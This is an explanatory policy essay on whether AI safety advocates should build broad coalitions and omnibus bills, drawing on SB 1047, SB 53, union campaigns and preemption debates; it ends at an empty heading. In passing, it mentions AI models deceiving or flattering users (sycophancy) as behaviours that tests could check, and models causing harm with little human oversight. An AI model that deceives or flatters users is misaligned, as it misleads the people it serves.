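# Political coalitions for AI regulation: should safety advocates join labour, ethics and disinformation groups in omnibus bills?

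## The question and the groups it concerns

On 29 September 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which would have required the developers of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models to take precautions against catastrophes. After the veto, some of the bill's supporters asked whether they had chosen the wrong kind of bill. They could try again with another bill on catastrophic risk alone, or they could join trade unions, actors, critics of AI's present harms and campaigners against disinformation, and combine everyone's demands in one large bill.

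The choice fell mainly to safety advocates, people and groups whose main concern is catastrophic or existential harm from the most capable AI systems. Existential harm means human extinction, or damage from which humanity could never recover. Their likely partners bring many members. For example, the Service Employees International Union (SEIU), which backed SB 1047, has nearly two million. But the partners want different things from a law, and some doubt the worst scenarios that worry safety advocates.

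### What SB 1047 would have required

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) used the computation and money spent on training as measurable stand-ins for capability. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetical operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on additional data) if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the operation counts but not the dollar figures. The journalist Garrison Lovely reported in *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (2024) that no known model had used that much computation as of that August.

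The bill set a high threshold for the "critical harms" it dealt with. These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Losses on the same scale also counted if a model caused them while acting with little human oversight and the same conduct by a person would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence. The bill also covered other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity, but it did not list biased hiring tools, lost acting jobs or faked campaign videos.

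Before training a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, build in a way to shut it down fully, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol would have explained how the developer would test for critical harms, which safeguards it would use and when it would shut the model down. The developer would have had to follow the protocol and publish a version without trade secrets and other sensitive passages. Before release, it would have had to test the model and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It could not have released a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year, and the developer would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general.

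The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. Where a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 per cent for a later violation. The bill also protected employees who reported dangers, required operators of large computing clusters to identify their biggest customers, and created a Board of Frontier Models to approve the state's regulations.

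Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, authored the bill. The bill passed the Assembly 49 to 15 and the Senate 29 to 9 in late August 2024, according to his office's press releases *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*.

### The veto

In his letter to the Senate, Newsom (2024) objected first to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so a law covering only the largest ones could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored where a system was used, for instance whether it made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and would have applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do. He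 still wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and that it might have to act without Congress.

Senator Scott Wiener complained in his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, that the governor had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill* quoted Newsom at a technology conference earlier that month on the bill's possible "chilling effect" on open-source developers and on his wish to keep California's dominance in the industry. Wiener had a point, because a bill that also covered smaller models would have increased both worries.

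The letter's passage on critical decisions and sensitive data touches on what critics of AI's present harms care about, but nothing in the letter suggests that Newsom wanted the other groups' causes in the same bill as SB 1047. The legislature was already taking up those causes in separate bills. Newsom praised it for sending him proposals on misinformation and deepfakes, online privacy, critical infrastructure and disruption at work, and he had signed more than a dozen AI bills in the previous 30 days. The law firm Pillsbury (2024) counted 38 AI bills sent to him that session.

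### A small bundle with late friends

SB 1047 was already a little more than a safety bill. It had three sponsors, which in California means outside organisations that propose a bill or help to write it, then campaign for it with the legislator. The first was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation in San Francisco. The second was Encode Justice, a group of young people who campaign on AI. The third was the Californian branch of Economic Security Project Action, a progressive group that works on inequality and corporate power. It contributed the idea for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would give researchers and start-ups cheap access to the machines that run AI models. Supporters of the bill later described a deal that combined what this group wanted with the safety provisions.

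The deal came early, since CalCompute was already in the version of the bill that senators heard in April (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act*, 2024). It also required little of the safety side, because the final text only set up a consortium to plan the cluster, and even that depended on money in a later state budget. After the veto, the 2025 successor bill, SB 53, kept CalCompute (California Legislature, 2025).

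The sponsors also described the danger in terms that outsiders could accept. Wiener and the leaders of Encode Justice and the Economic Security branch told Lovely that they were far more worried about catastrophes than about human extinction. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm said in a report by the San Francisco broadcaster KQED that people could support the bill without finding killer-robot scenarios plausible.

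In September, while the bill was on Newsom's desk, he received a letter of support from SAG-AFTRA, the union of about 160,000 screen actors and other performers. The letter appeared in The Verge's *Actors union and women’s groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024). The union pointed to the bill's safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons. It said performers in particular should care because of deepfake pornography and the theft of their likenesses, neither of which is a critical harm under SB 1047. The National Organization for Women also wrote to him, arguing that AI disasters would fall hardest on vulnerable groups, including women. Its president, Christian Nunes, told The Verge that she saw the bill as part of a larger effort to hold big technology companies to account.

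On 24 September more than 125 actors, directors, producers and musicians followed with an open letter. They thanked Newsom for signing two bills the week before on digital replicas (computer-made copies of a performer's voice or body) and urged him to sign SB 1047 because it was "about protecting everyone" (Los Angeles Times, *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI safety bill*, 2024). SAG-AFTRA was following 18 other AI bills that year, mostly on matters that directly concerned entertainers. SB 1047 was the first bill it had backed outside its own industry.

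How much the actors cared about catastrophic risk is open to dispute. The policy analyst Dean Ball, who opposed the bill, wrote in *What Comes After SB 1047?* (2024) that they knew little about the subject and would support anything that hurt AI. The comedian Adam Conover's comments partly support this view. He dismissed much of the talk of a robot uprising as marketing, and backed the bill because he thought the industry's billionaires were running real risks. Others were closer to the safety advocates' view. The actor Sean Astin, a member of the union's national board, wrote to Newsom that no other bill tried to regulate the largest models. Jason George, also on the board, compared Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who left Google to warn about the technology, to Robert Oppenheimer. All these statements were made during a campaign, so they are better evidence of what the actors were willing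 to sign than of what the union would have given up for the bill.

SAG-AFTRA never had to give up anything. AB 2602, one of the two replica bills, was among the union's "top legislative priorities", its chief negotiator said in the Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA celebrates passage of California AI bill regulating use of digital replicas* (2024). Newsom signed it at the union's headquarters twelve days before he vetoed SB 1047. Some of the celebrities felt that he had played them, according to a person in touch with them who spoke to The Verge before the veto. Because the bills were separate, Newsom could please the actors and still turn down the safety advocates. If one bill had contained both measures, he would have had to sign both or neither.

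After the veto, Rob Wiblin raised that possibility on the social network X. Wiblin hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation with roots in the effective altruism movement. In a post that Ball reprinted, he asked, "should AI x-risk folks join a popular front for an Omnibus AI Bill". (X-risk is short for existential risk, and "popular front" recalls the alliances of left-wing and centrist parties against fascism in the 1930s.) His bill would have contained all of SB 1047, plus rules addressing the concerns of unions, actors, AI ethics groups and people worried about disinformation or the safety of current systems. Ball urged safety advocates to refuse and to break SB 1047 into smaller pieces instead. Some of SB 1047's supporters replied that safety advocates should see what each side offered and take the better deal.

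### The four groups

Safety advocates include the Center for AI Safety, Encode Justice and the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored SB 53. They typically want the law to require developers to test frontier models for catastrophic dangers and put safeguards in place, which was the core of SB 1047.

The main labour groups are SAG-AFTRA, the SEIU and the Writers Guild of America. Actors and screenwriters both went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, and the actors won a rule that studios must get a performer's informed consent before making a digital replica. AB 2602 put a similar protection into law by restricting contracts that sign away the use of a performer's voice or likeness when the performer had no lawyer or union to represent them.

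Ethics groups are people and organisations concerned mainly with present harm from AI, such as discrimination, surveillance and exploitation. Well-known examples are the Algorithmic Justice League, which the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini founded after her work on racial bias in face recognition, and the Distributed AI Research Institute of Timnit Gebru, a former Google researcher. AB 2930, a bill of the kind they tend to want, also went before the legislature in 2024. It would have required developers to assess the impact of their systems and outlawed discriminatory AI in housing, finance, insurance, health care and other fields, with a fine of up to $25,000 per violation. KQED reported that its author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, withdrew it after a Senate committee narrowed it to employment.

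Disinformation groups seek rules on false or deceptive content, including AI-made deepfakes in elections. Public Citizen, a national consumer organisation, campaigns for such rules, as does the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, a project of the good-government group California Common Cause. They typically want the law to ban deceptive AI-made material about candidates or require a label on it. Newsom signed bills on false content in political advertisements the same day he signed the actors' bills.

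By the end of September 2024, the actors and the disinformation groups had won laws through their own bills, while the safety advocates' and ethics groups' bills had failed. At that point, an omnibus bill had the least to offer the safety advocates' new partners.

The boundaries between the four groups are loose. SAG-AFTRA campaigns against deepfakes as well as to protect jobs, and the National Organization for Women and Economic Security Project Action do not fit neatly into any of the groups.

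### Wide alliances and wide bills

A narrow bill deals with one kind of AI harm, which for safety advocates means the catastrophic risks of frontier models. An omnibus bill combines provisions on several subjects, and legislators vote on it as a whole. Wiblin asked about an alliance and a bill together, and much of the later debate also combines the two, but a group can broaden its alliance without broadening its bill, or the reverse.

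| | Narrow bill | Omnibus bill |
|---|---|---|
| **Groups with the same main concern** | AB 2602: a performers' union wins rules on digital replicas | Hypothetical: safety advocates add clauses on jobs and deepfakes to a frontier-model bill by themselves, in the hope of attracting votes |
| **Groups with different main concerns** | SB 1047 in September 2024: unions, women's groups and safety advocates support rules on catastrophic risk | Wiblin's proposal: all the groups support one bill that contains the demands of each |

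CalCompute makes SB 1047 slightly closer to an omnibus bill than its cell implies. Even so, the bill is the best evidence from 2024 that a broad coalition, meaning an alliance of groups with different main concerns, does not need an omnibus bill. One partner received a clause, but the SEIU, SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women supported the bill without receiving any that met their central concerns. It is harder to tell how much their support helped, because the bill had large majorities in both chambers and the governor still vetoed it.

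Groups can also combine forces in a blocking coalition, whose members only have to agree on what to stop. The table leaves this option out because it needs no bill. One formed against SB 1047. Business associations called the bill beyond repair in the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) and asked for a national approach. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz spoke up for start-ups. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from Silicon Valley, thought the science of AI safety was too young to legislate on. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, opposed the bill, as did Marc Andreessen, the firm's Trump-supporting co-founder. A veto was enough for all of them, so they did not have to agree on what a good AI law would look like.

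The call for a national approach raises the issue of preemption, in which a federal law displaces state law on the same subject. SB 1047 included a clause that withdrew the bill's main chapter wherever federal law preempted it. Wiener told Lovely that he would prefer one strong federal law but did not expect Congress to pass it. A weak federal law that preempted state rules on AI in general could displace the actors' and the disinformation groups' new laws, along with any future version of SB 1047. That risk gives all four groups a reason to form a blocking coalition of their own.

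## The case for joining a broad alliance and an omnibus bill

Some safety advocates favour wider alliances, but most of their reasons leave open whether the allies' demands belong in one bill. The few reasons that support an omnibus bill are about bargaining, and they depend heavily on what the other groups and the industry would do.

### A common source of harm

Since at least 2023, some safety advocates have argued that catastrophic and present harms from AI have the same cause, which is that a handful of companies decide what to build and when to release it, while the people who bear the risks have no say. On this view, the dispute over how capable AI is matters little in politics. If today's systems are unreliable and only sound clever, companies use talk of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to distract from the harm their products already do. If superintelligence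 is close, the same companies are risking everyone's lives. In both cases, ethics groups and safety advocates should want slower research, less hype and more public control over the companies.

Almost everyone in both camps would agree that a small number of companies build the most capable models and that the public has little influence over them. Agreeing on this does not mean the two camps need the same remedies, and three possible rules show how much remedies can differ. A licensing rule would require developers to get the government's permission before training a frontier model. A bias audit would check whether hiring software disadvantages applicants because of their race or sex. A notice rule would make employers warn workers some months before automating their jobs.

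| Rule | Who would have to comply | Harm it would reduce | Harm it would leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Licence for frontier training** | A few developers of the largest models | Catastrophes caused by new frontier models; perhaps some job losses, if it slowed AI progress | Discrimination by smaller or existing systems |
| **Bias audit for hiring software** | Employers and software vendors | Discrimination in hiring | Catastrophes and job losses |
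| **Notice before automation** | Employers of all kinds | Some of the hardship of losing a job | Catastrophes, discrimination and most of the job losses themselves |

The rules barely overlap. The audit and the notice rule would apply mainly to the thousands of employers and vendors that make hiring and layoff decisions, rather than to the companies that the argument blames.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* (2024) that rules on particular uses of AI do essentially nothing about existential risk, because the danger comes from the existence of a sufficiently capable model. Once a developer has released such a model, especially in a form that anyone can download and modify, a law that punishes misuse comes too late. Other critics within the safety movement have argued, conversely, that a halt to training ever larger language models would do little for people with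 other worries about AI.

Defenders of the argument can reply that these are the wrong rules to test. Legal liability for what a model produces, outside audits, and protection for employees who report wrongdoing all act on the developers themselves, and could reduce several harms at once. An employee could use the same whistleblower law to report that a company had hidden a security failure or a finding of racial bias. This reply is sound, but such measures are only part of what each group wants. They give the groups a reason to campaign together against the companies, but not to put training licences and hiring audits in one bill, since each rule would work just as well in a law of its own.

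### Members and votes

Safety advocates have expert support and some money, but few voters. The forum post *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist* (2024) quotes a press release in which the bill's sponsors listed its supporters after the veto. The list included more than 70 academic researchers and more than 120 employees of frontier AI companies. Most of the organisations with a large membership came from outside the safety movement. They included the SEIU, SAG-AFTRA, the United Food and Commercial Workers, the Iron Workers and the California Federation of Labor Unions.

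The AI industry has a lot of money to spend against safety laws. Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by venture capitalists and AI executives, has reported raising more than $75 million and claims to have raised $140 million, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026). Alex McCoy, who leads work with the left at the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that AI safety could never match this power "unless it is allied to constituencies who can lend their power together". Some supporters of SB 1047 similarly thought the bill was vetoed because investors who opposed it had spent decades gaining political influence, while the safety movement was new to politics and had few favours to call in.

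Newsom vetoed SB 1047 despite the unions' support, which counts against this argument. Defenders can answer that SAG-AFTRA had nothing of its own at stake in the bill. If a veto would also kill a union's own clause, the union has a much stronger reason to use its influence with the governor. This extends the argument from an alliance to an omnibus bill. But a union that can win a law through its own bill, as the actors did, has little reason to tie its demands to a more controversial measure.

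Labour may be more interested in a combined bill at the federal level. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the unions, wants Congress to set baseline protections centred on workers' rights and livelihoods. It warns against a framework so narrow or rigid that it leaves workers exposed to new risks. It also favours floor preemption, in which a federal minimum overrides weaker state laws but leaves more protective ones in force. Unions that share this position would have little reason to help pass a federal law on catastrophic risk alone, and would have reason to oppose one that overrode state protections for workers.

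Opponents of an alliance fear that powerful partners would give up the safety clauses in the final bargaining. Supporters can reply that if the other groups are strong enough to push safety advocates aside, safety advocates are probably too weak to win alone, so they lose little by joining. But political strength depends on the setting. A small group of experts may do well with a technical bill that few people care about and badly in a negotiation among large organisations.

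### A mass movement

Several recent writers think safety advocates should help build a popular movement of their own as well as seek help from existing organisations. For years, as Transformer described, the AI safety field talked mostly to researchers, executives and policymakers. It avoided the wider public partly because it feared publicity might set off a race to build superintelligence. As a result, it had few people to mobilise. A protest against the AI race outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026 drew a couple of hundred people at most.

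Many more people are anxious about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. McCoy expects the protests that matter to be about these subjects. He calls them symptoms, and sees the disease as a group of unaccountable billionaire investors and executives. This common-source argument also gives people who worry about a data centre near their child's school a reason to care about frontier models.

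John Sherman, the president of the AI Risk Network, says existential risk is his main concern, but he thinks the movement has to take "side roads" to reach it. He wants safety groups to seek out people worried about their children or about data centres, and to recruit ordinary people who can speak about AI in their own communities. Akshyae Singh, a co-founder of The Frame, runs an eight-week programme for people who make AI safety videos for YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. Other advocates want experienced organisers to train safety advocates and send them to town halls, unions and churches. The Pittsburgh AI Safety Coalition is an early attempt at this. Its members include a student effective altruism group, the Pitt Democrats and two unions with about 1,000 members each, but one of its main aims is narrow: a treaty on AI between the United States and China.

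Transformer also argued that a movement would give angry people something better to do than commit violence. In April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written online about existential risk from AI, and many social media users celebrated the attack. Transformer noted that decades of climate activism had not led to the violence against oil executives that one might expect if talk of catastrophe reliably radicalised people.

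The attack on Altman's home is weak evidence for this claim. The suspect had reportedly posted 34 messages in the online forum of PauseAI, an activist group that condemned the attack, so he already knew of an organised outlet. Movements that appeal to anger also have to control what their speakers say. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with Sherman a little over two weeks after hiring him, when recordings surfaced of him saying the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the labs down. Sherman said he regretted his language and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the companies' work down.

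The commentator Anton Leicht rejects the plan for a popular movement. He told Transformer that a movement trying to address everyone's concerns would end up dropping existential risk. He also doubts that the demands that draw crowds, such as a moratorium on data centres, make good policy. He thinks the safety community's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could ruin both.

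One answer is that the public already gives existential risk low priority, so it has little to lose in a broad alliance. Transformer cited a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic in which existential risk ranked last among concerns about AI in every demographic group. But that result also supports Leicht, because people who join a movement over jobs or data centres may not object when their leaders trade away a clause on biological weapons. To avoid this, safety groups would have to persuade their new allies that such risks matter, as well as recruit them.

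These writers don't ask safety groups to do anything that requires an omnibus bill, but one of McCoy's predictions could support joining one. He expects Congress to act on AI in any case, and thinks the groups that take part will shape the result. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz worried that other groups might write broad AI bills without protections against existential risk. If such a bill is already moving, safety advocates can't choose a narrow law instead and can only try to get their own provisions included.

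### The compromise that failed

After the veto, some of SB 1047's supporters argued that the bill had already been the compromise, since it placed light duties on only the largest models. Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, came to favour the bill after legislators took up its suggestions, but OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it. These supporters saw no reason to weaken the bill again unless Dean Ball could show that some group of opponents would then accept it. They therefore proposed taking the better deal, whether it came from moderates like Ball or from the left.

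This argument doesn't require the partners to agree about much. Its supporters pointed out that the United States and its European allies had worked with socialists they distrusted to defeat Nazi Germany, and had kept their own political systems. The left would have to be willing to join, and there were some signs in 2024 that it was. Left-wing critics had often suspected safety advocates of exaggerating AI's power to the companies' benefit, but the fight over SB 1047 showed that these advocates would oppose large technology companies. Nathan Robinson, the editor of the socialist magazine Current Affairs, wrote that he had once dismissed most claims about AI's disruptive power as hype but had changed his mind.

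SB 53 was Senator Wiener's milder successor to SB 1047, and the industry's response to it in 2025 at first seemed to confirm that moderating a bill was useless. Opponents who had complained about liability under SB 1047 now complained about paperwork, trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* (2025). "Some of these folks are just never going to be happy," said Nathan Calvin, who had worked on both bills.

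Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) credited a campaign of several years by Wiener and the bill's sponsors. The governor was the opponent who mattered most, and he accepted a weaker version, so the bill didn't need to win over every company. Other states followed a similar path. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found an emerging consensus around safety frameworks, which set out how a developer will manage severe risks, and counted New York's RAISE Act and bills in Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts as part of it. Ball had suggested transparency rules among other smaller pieces in *What Comes After SB 1047?*, and he was right that a smaller bill could succeed, at least on transparency.

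The strongest reply is that the smaller laws left out important protections. The original RAISE Act would have banned developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage from causes such as biological weapons. *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* reported that Governor Kathy Hochul signed a version without this ban, with lower fines and more time to report safety incidents. Moderation did produce laws, but in New York it meant losing the rule that could have kept a dangerous model off the market.

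The main difficulty with comparing deals is that nobody knows whether unions or ethics groups would have fought to keep that rule. Rob Wiblin raised the idea of an omnibus bill as a question on social media, and the few friendly articles in socialist magazines contained no promise of votes. If the other groups made a firm offer that protected the strongest safety provisions, this argument would support an omnibus bill more directly than any other argument does. Until then, it gives safety advocates a reason to ask those groups for their terms.

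### The threat of a broader law

An omnibus bill might also help safety advocates even if it never passes. Companies might accept a narrow law if they expected the alternative to be a broad one that they disliked more.

The companies have reasons to dislike a broad law. In *What Comes After SB 1047?*, Ball pointed out that anyone seeking a contract with the state of California already had to document all their uses of generative AI, and he feared that lawmakers would extend such paperwork across the economy. He thought limiting it to "high stakes" uses would not help much, because officials interpret such terms broadly. Critical infrastructure, for example, officially includes casinos and ballparks. Mowshowitz expected an ever-growing list of things that businesses must make AI do or stop it from doing, as in the European Union's AI Act.

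After the veto, Samuel Hammond, an economist who writes on AI policy, predicted that SB 1047's opponents would regret rejecting the narrow approach, and that California's next attempt would be a "SAG-AFTRA bill from hell". Ball complained that one of the bill's co-sponsors was already threatening to return with "new allies". Mowshowitz quoted both remarks. Hammond was warning about what other people would do. A threat to pursue a broad law works only if the industry believes that the law could pass, that its backers would go through with it, and that accepting the narrow bill would make the broad one go away.

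Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, met these conditions in 2018. He spent nearly $3.5 million to put a data privacy initiative before California's voters, according to CapRadio's *How One California Voter Conquered the Trillion Dollar Tech Industry* (2018). A governor can't veto an initiative that voters approve. Mactaggart promised to withdraw his if the legislature passed a privacy bill, AB 375, and the governor signed it by a fixed date. Lawmakers received the amended bill only a day before the deadline, Capitol Weekly reported, and approved it 69 to 0 in the Assembly and 36 to 0 in the Senate. CalMatters (2018) quoted Joel Anderson, a Republican senator, admitting that legislators had known privacy was important but had ignored it because it was controversial. The article also predicted that technology lobbyists would push for changes the following year.

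A law that opponents accept under pressure is easy to weaken once the pressure is gone. Legislators soon published a first set of technical amendments to the privacy act, and *Will CaCPA's originators regret their deal with the CA Legislature*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, predicted a long series of changes. But Mactaggart and his colleagues knew of this risk when they made the deal, and they still got a law that the legislature would not have passed without them.

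Mactaggart's method is harder to apply to an omnibus bill. His initiative dealt only with privacy, and he could withdraw it. If safety advocates dropped an omnibus bill in return for a narrow one, the unions and ethics groups would lose their clauses. Partners who foresee this may refuse to join, or they may keep pushing the broad bill after the safety advocates settle, in which case the industry would gain little by settling.

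Many safety advocates would also be threatening to pass rules they think are bad. Mowshowitz is willing to accept stronger rules on deepfakes or copyright than he would like if safety advocates get what they need in return, but he refuses to back a destructive bill. Companies can read such statements, so they would take the threat more seriously from a union that wants the rules for their own sake.

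A more recent Californian case shows both the value and the drawbacks of threatening a ballot initiative. In 2025, Newsom vetoed a bill that would have barred companies from offering AI chatbots to children unless they could ensure that the chatbots would not discuss sex with them or encourage self-harm. The child-safety group Common Sense Media then planned a ballot initiative with new restrictions. OpenAI responded with a rival initiative that largely repeated existing law, CalMatters (2026) reported, and both texts said that the initiative with more votes would win. A company with enough money can therefore weaken a ballot threat by putting a competing initiative to voters.

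In January 2026, the two sides merged their initiatives. The joint version required independent audits but dropped individuals' right to sue and left enforcement to the attorney general, according to Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026). In a statement about the deal, Common Sense Media still promised to pursue "every avenue, from the legislature to the ballot". That September, Newsom signed more than ten bills on children's safety online, including one that requires operators of companion chatbots to assess risks. OpenAI publicly supported that bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026).

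The order of events is consistent with the ballot threat having helped, but legislators were also under other pressures. The parents of a teenager who died by suicide had sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. In the month before the signing, Meta had agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle a case brought by California and 28 other states over harm to children (Education Week, *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media*, 2026).

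The January deal also divided the campaigners. Other online safety groups criticised the joint initiative, and some child-safety advocates said its protections were insufficient, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* (2026). These critics wanted the same kind of law as Common Sense Media, but a settlement that covered only frontier models would give unions and disinformation groups nothing they had asked for.

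## The case for narrow safety bills and a deal with industry

Dean Ball and Anton Leicht both think that safety advocates should bargain with the industry and leave the other groups' demands out of the bill, but for different reasons. Ball disliked the laws he expected a broad alliance to pass. Leicht, who studies the politics of AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, expected such an alliance to pass laws that do little about catastrophic risk. By October 2025, both had proposed federal safety rules for frontier models in exchange for preemption of a wider set of state AI laws.

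### Ball's reply to Wiblin

Ball answered Rob Wiblin in *What Comes After SB 1047?*, the day after the bill was vetoed. He thought a popular front might well be "the path of least resistance", because the public dislikes AI and politicians like to regulate. But he worried about the paperwork he expected a broad law to create, and about what the alliance would do to the safety movement.

Ball saw safety advocates as mostly pro-science, optimistic about technology and wary of large state interventions in the economy. He thought their theories of intelligence were often naive, but credited them with seeing AI's importance long before he and many others did. He expected that if they joined "the unions and the misinformation crusaders", they would take on their partners' general dislike of technology and become one more left-wing cause. They would then lose people like him, who want AI to transform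 the world but accept that this may not go well by default.

This loss matters to safety advocates only if technology optimists would help them pass laws, and in 2024 few did. Ball himself had wanted to stop the main bill of the movement he was advising. In June 2024, three months before the veto, he and the law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued in *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation* that states should leave the regulation of AI models to the federal government.

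SB 1047 covered so much, he argued, that the public debated only its liability rules, and almost nobody discussed the requirement that data centres identify their customers. He suggested instead taking up frontier model audits, protection for company whistleblowers, and transparency separately. He expected something sensible to result if safety advocates put real effort into any one of them.

Splitting a bill lets legislators examine each part, but it also lets them pass the easy parts and drop the hard ones. Companies can easily meet a requirement to publish a safety policy, but an outside audit is harder for them to accept because it might find that they have broken that policy. State legislation up to 2026 fits this pattern. CSIS found that the most demanding proposals failed, while more modest ones that mirror what the industry already does became law. Such laws change industry practice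 the least.

### How a safety group loses its clause

In February 2025, in *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This*, Leicht advised safety advocates against "politically poisoned wins", such as safety language in a large state AI bill. He warned that if another clause in that bill drove a few start-ups out of the state, opponents would blame the safety movement. He had the same worry about allying with workers opposed to automation or environmentalists opposed to data centres.

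Leicht's fuller argument, in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* (October 2025), is about bargaining power. It starts from the premise that voters come to care about AI when it affects something they already care about, which in 2025 meant jobs and children's safety. Politicians then write laws to address those worries. Leicht saw no sign that the same thing was happening with frontier risk, and he did not expect a near-disaster or a popular movement to change that.

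Laws that come out of such worries can be useless against catastrophes. In *AI & Child Safety*, for example, Leicht expected children to get around age checks for chatbots, as they have on social media and pornography sites, and companies to blame the child or the parents when something went wrong. Even a perfect age check would not stop an adult from using a model to design a weapon.

Stopping a law is different from writing one. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2025) listed five areas of state policy that this and a related Senate proposal put at risk: consumer protection, government use of AI, children's online safety, transparency and the harms of generative AI. It warned that the proposals would also curb bills on frontier AI like SB 1047. Almost every group that cared about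 AI stood to lose a law, so uniting against the moratorium was easy.

Leicht expected these groups to diverge once they had to agree on a bill. A union worried about layoffs can ask for a law on layoffs. It gains nothing from adding rules on biological weapons, which may create new opposition to the bill. Some states already require basic transparency about frontier models, and the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tests them, so safety advocates' remaining requests are more technical and overlap less with what other groups want.

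Leicht fairly states the safety advocates' answer to this, which is that they could stay in the alliance as junior members and make small improvements to its bills. For example, a child-safety law could also give CAISI more power, and a law on jobs could make developers disclose more about their business.

Leicht thinks this underrates how easily a clause can be cut from a bill. When a child-safety bill is close to passing, companies might offer to drop their opposition if its sponsors cut the section on frontier models. The child-safety groups could then save the section only by putting their own bill at risk, and he sees few reasons to believe they would. Safety groups bring money and expertise, but these matter less as their partners gain support among voters.

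He also thinks many safety advocates misread their own position. As the public turns against AI, safety advocates gain ground on the accelerationists, his name for people who want AI to develop fast under few rules. But the same shift makes the contest between these two small camps less important to AI policy as a whole, so a safety group can be winning it and still lose influence over what Congress passes.

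The last part of the mechanism is money from Leading the Future, the industry's network of political committees, which had announced $100 million by then. Leicht imagined its staff phoning congressional offices, mentioning the money, and reading out a list of organisations to avoid. A member of Congress can't easily refuse to meet parents or unions, but can stop meeting safety groups with almost no political damage. In a second essay a week later, Leicht added that safety advocates make a convenient target among Republicans because no faction of the party would defend them, whereas dismissing worries about jobs or mental health would anger powerful members.

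A "Christmas tree" bill, to which each group adds its own provision, is especially vulnerable to this tactic. The industry may be unable to defeat a bill that protects children and workers, but it can still use its influence to remove the few clauses that voters don't care about. Leicht feared that coalition partners would then notice that safety groups attracted hostile lobbyists and would start to meet without them. He said none of this had happened yet.

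Shakeel Hashim, who edits the newsletter Transformer, thought the threat from industry money was overstated. Leading the Future modelled itself on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's political committee, and Transformer's *A deal not worth making* said there was only weak evidence that Fairshake had swung elections. But a committee can frighten legislators without swinging an election, so this does not fully answer Leicht. Safety advocates also got their own political committee in November 2025. In *The Night Before Preemption*, Leicht put the two sides' combined commitments at $150 million, which implies about $50 million for safety. He doubted that this money could protect every legislator, since many would rather their race not become a battleground.

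Frontier safety may not need its own clause. Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks* reports that Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, wants federal transparency and audit rules that cover a company's safety practices in general, including those for risks to children. Opponents couldn't cut the frontier rules from such a law without also weakening the protection of children.

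Leicht himself moved towards this idea in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* (2026), where he wrote that "isolated frontier safety policy is rarely effective" and advised tying it closely to problems that voters notice. A child-safety law could, for instance, require tests for deception and for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. He still rejected trading support by putting a frontier clause in a bill with unrelated ones. He now favours a carefully designed law on a popular subject, which differs from both SB 1047 and Wiblin's omnibus bill. This approach works only for risks related to a problem that voters notice. Tests for sycophancy, for example, would not show whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

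### Safety rules in exchange for preemption

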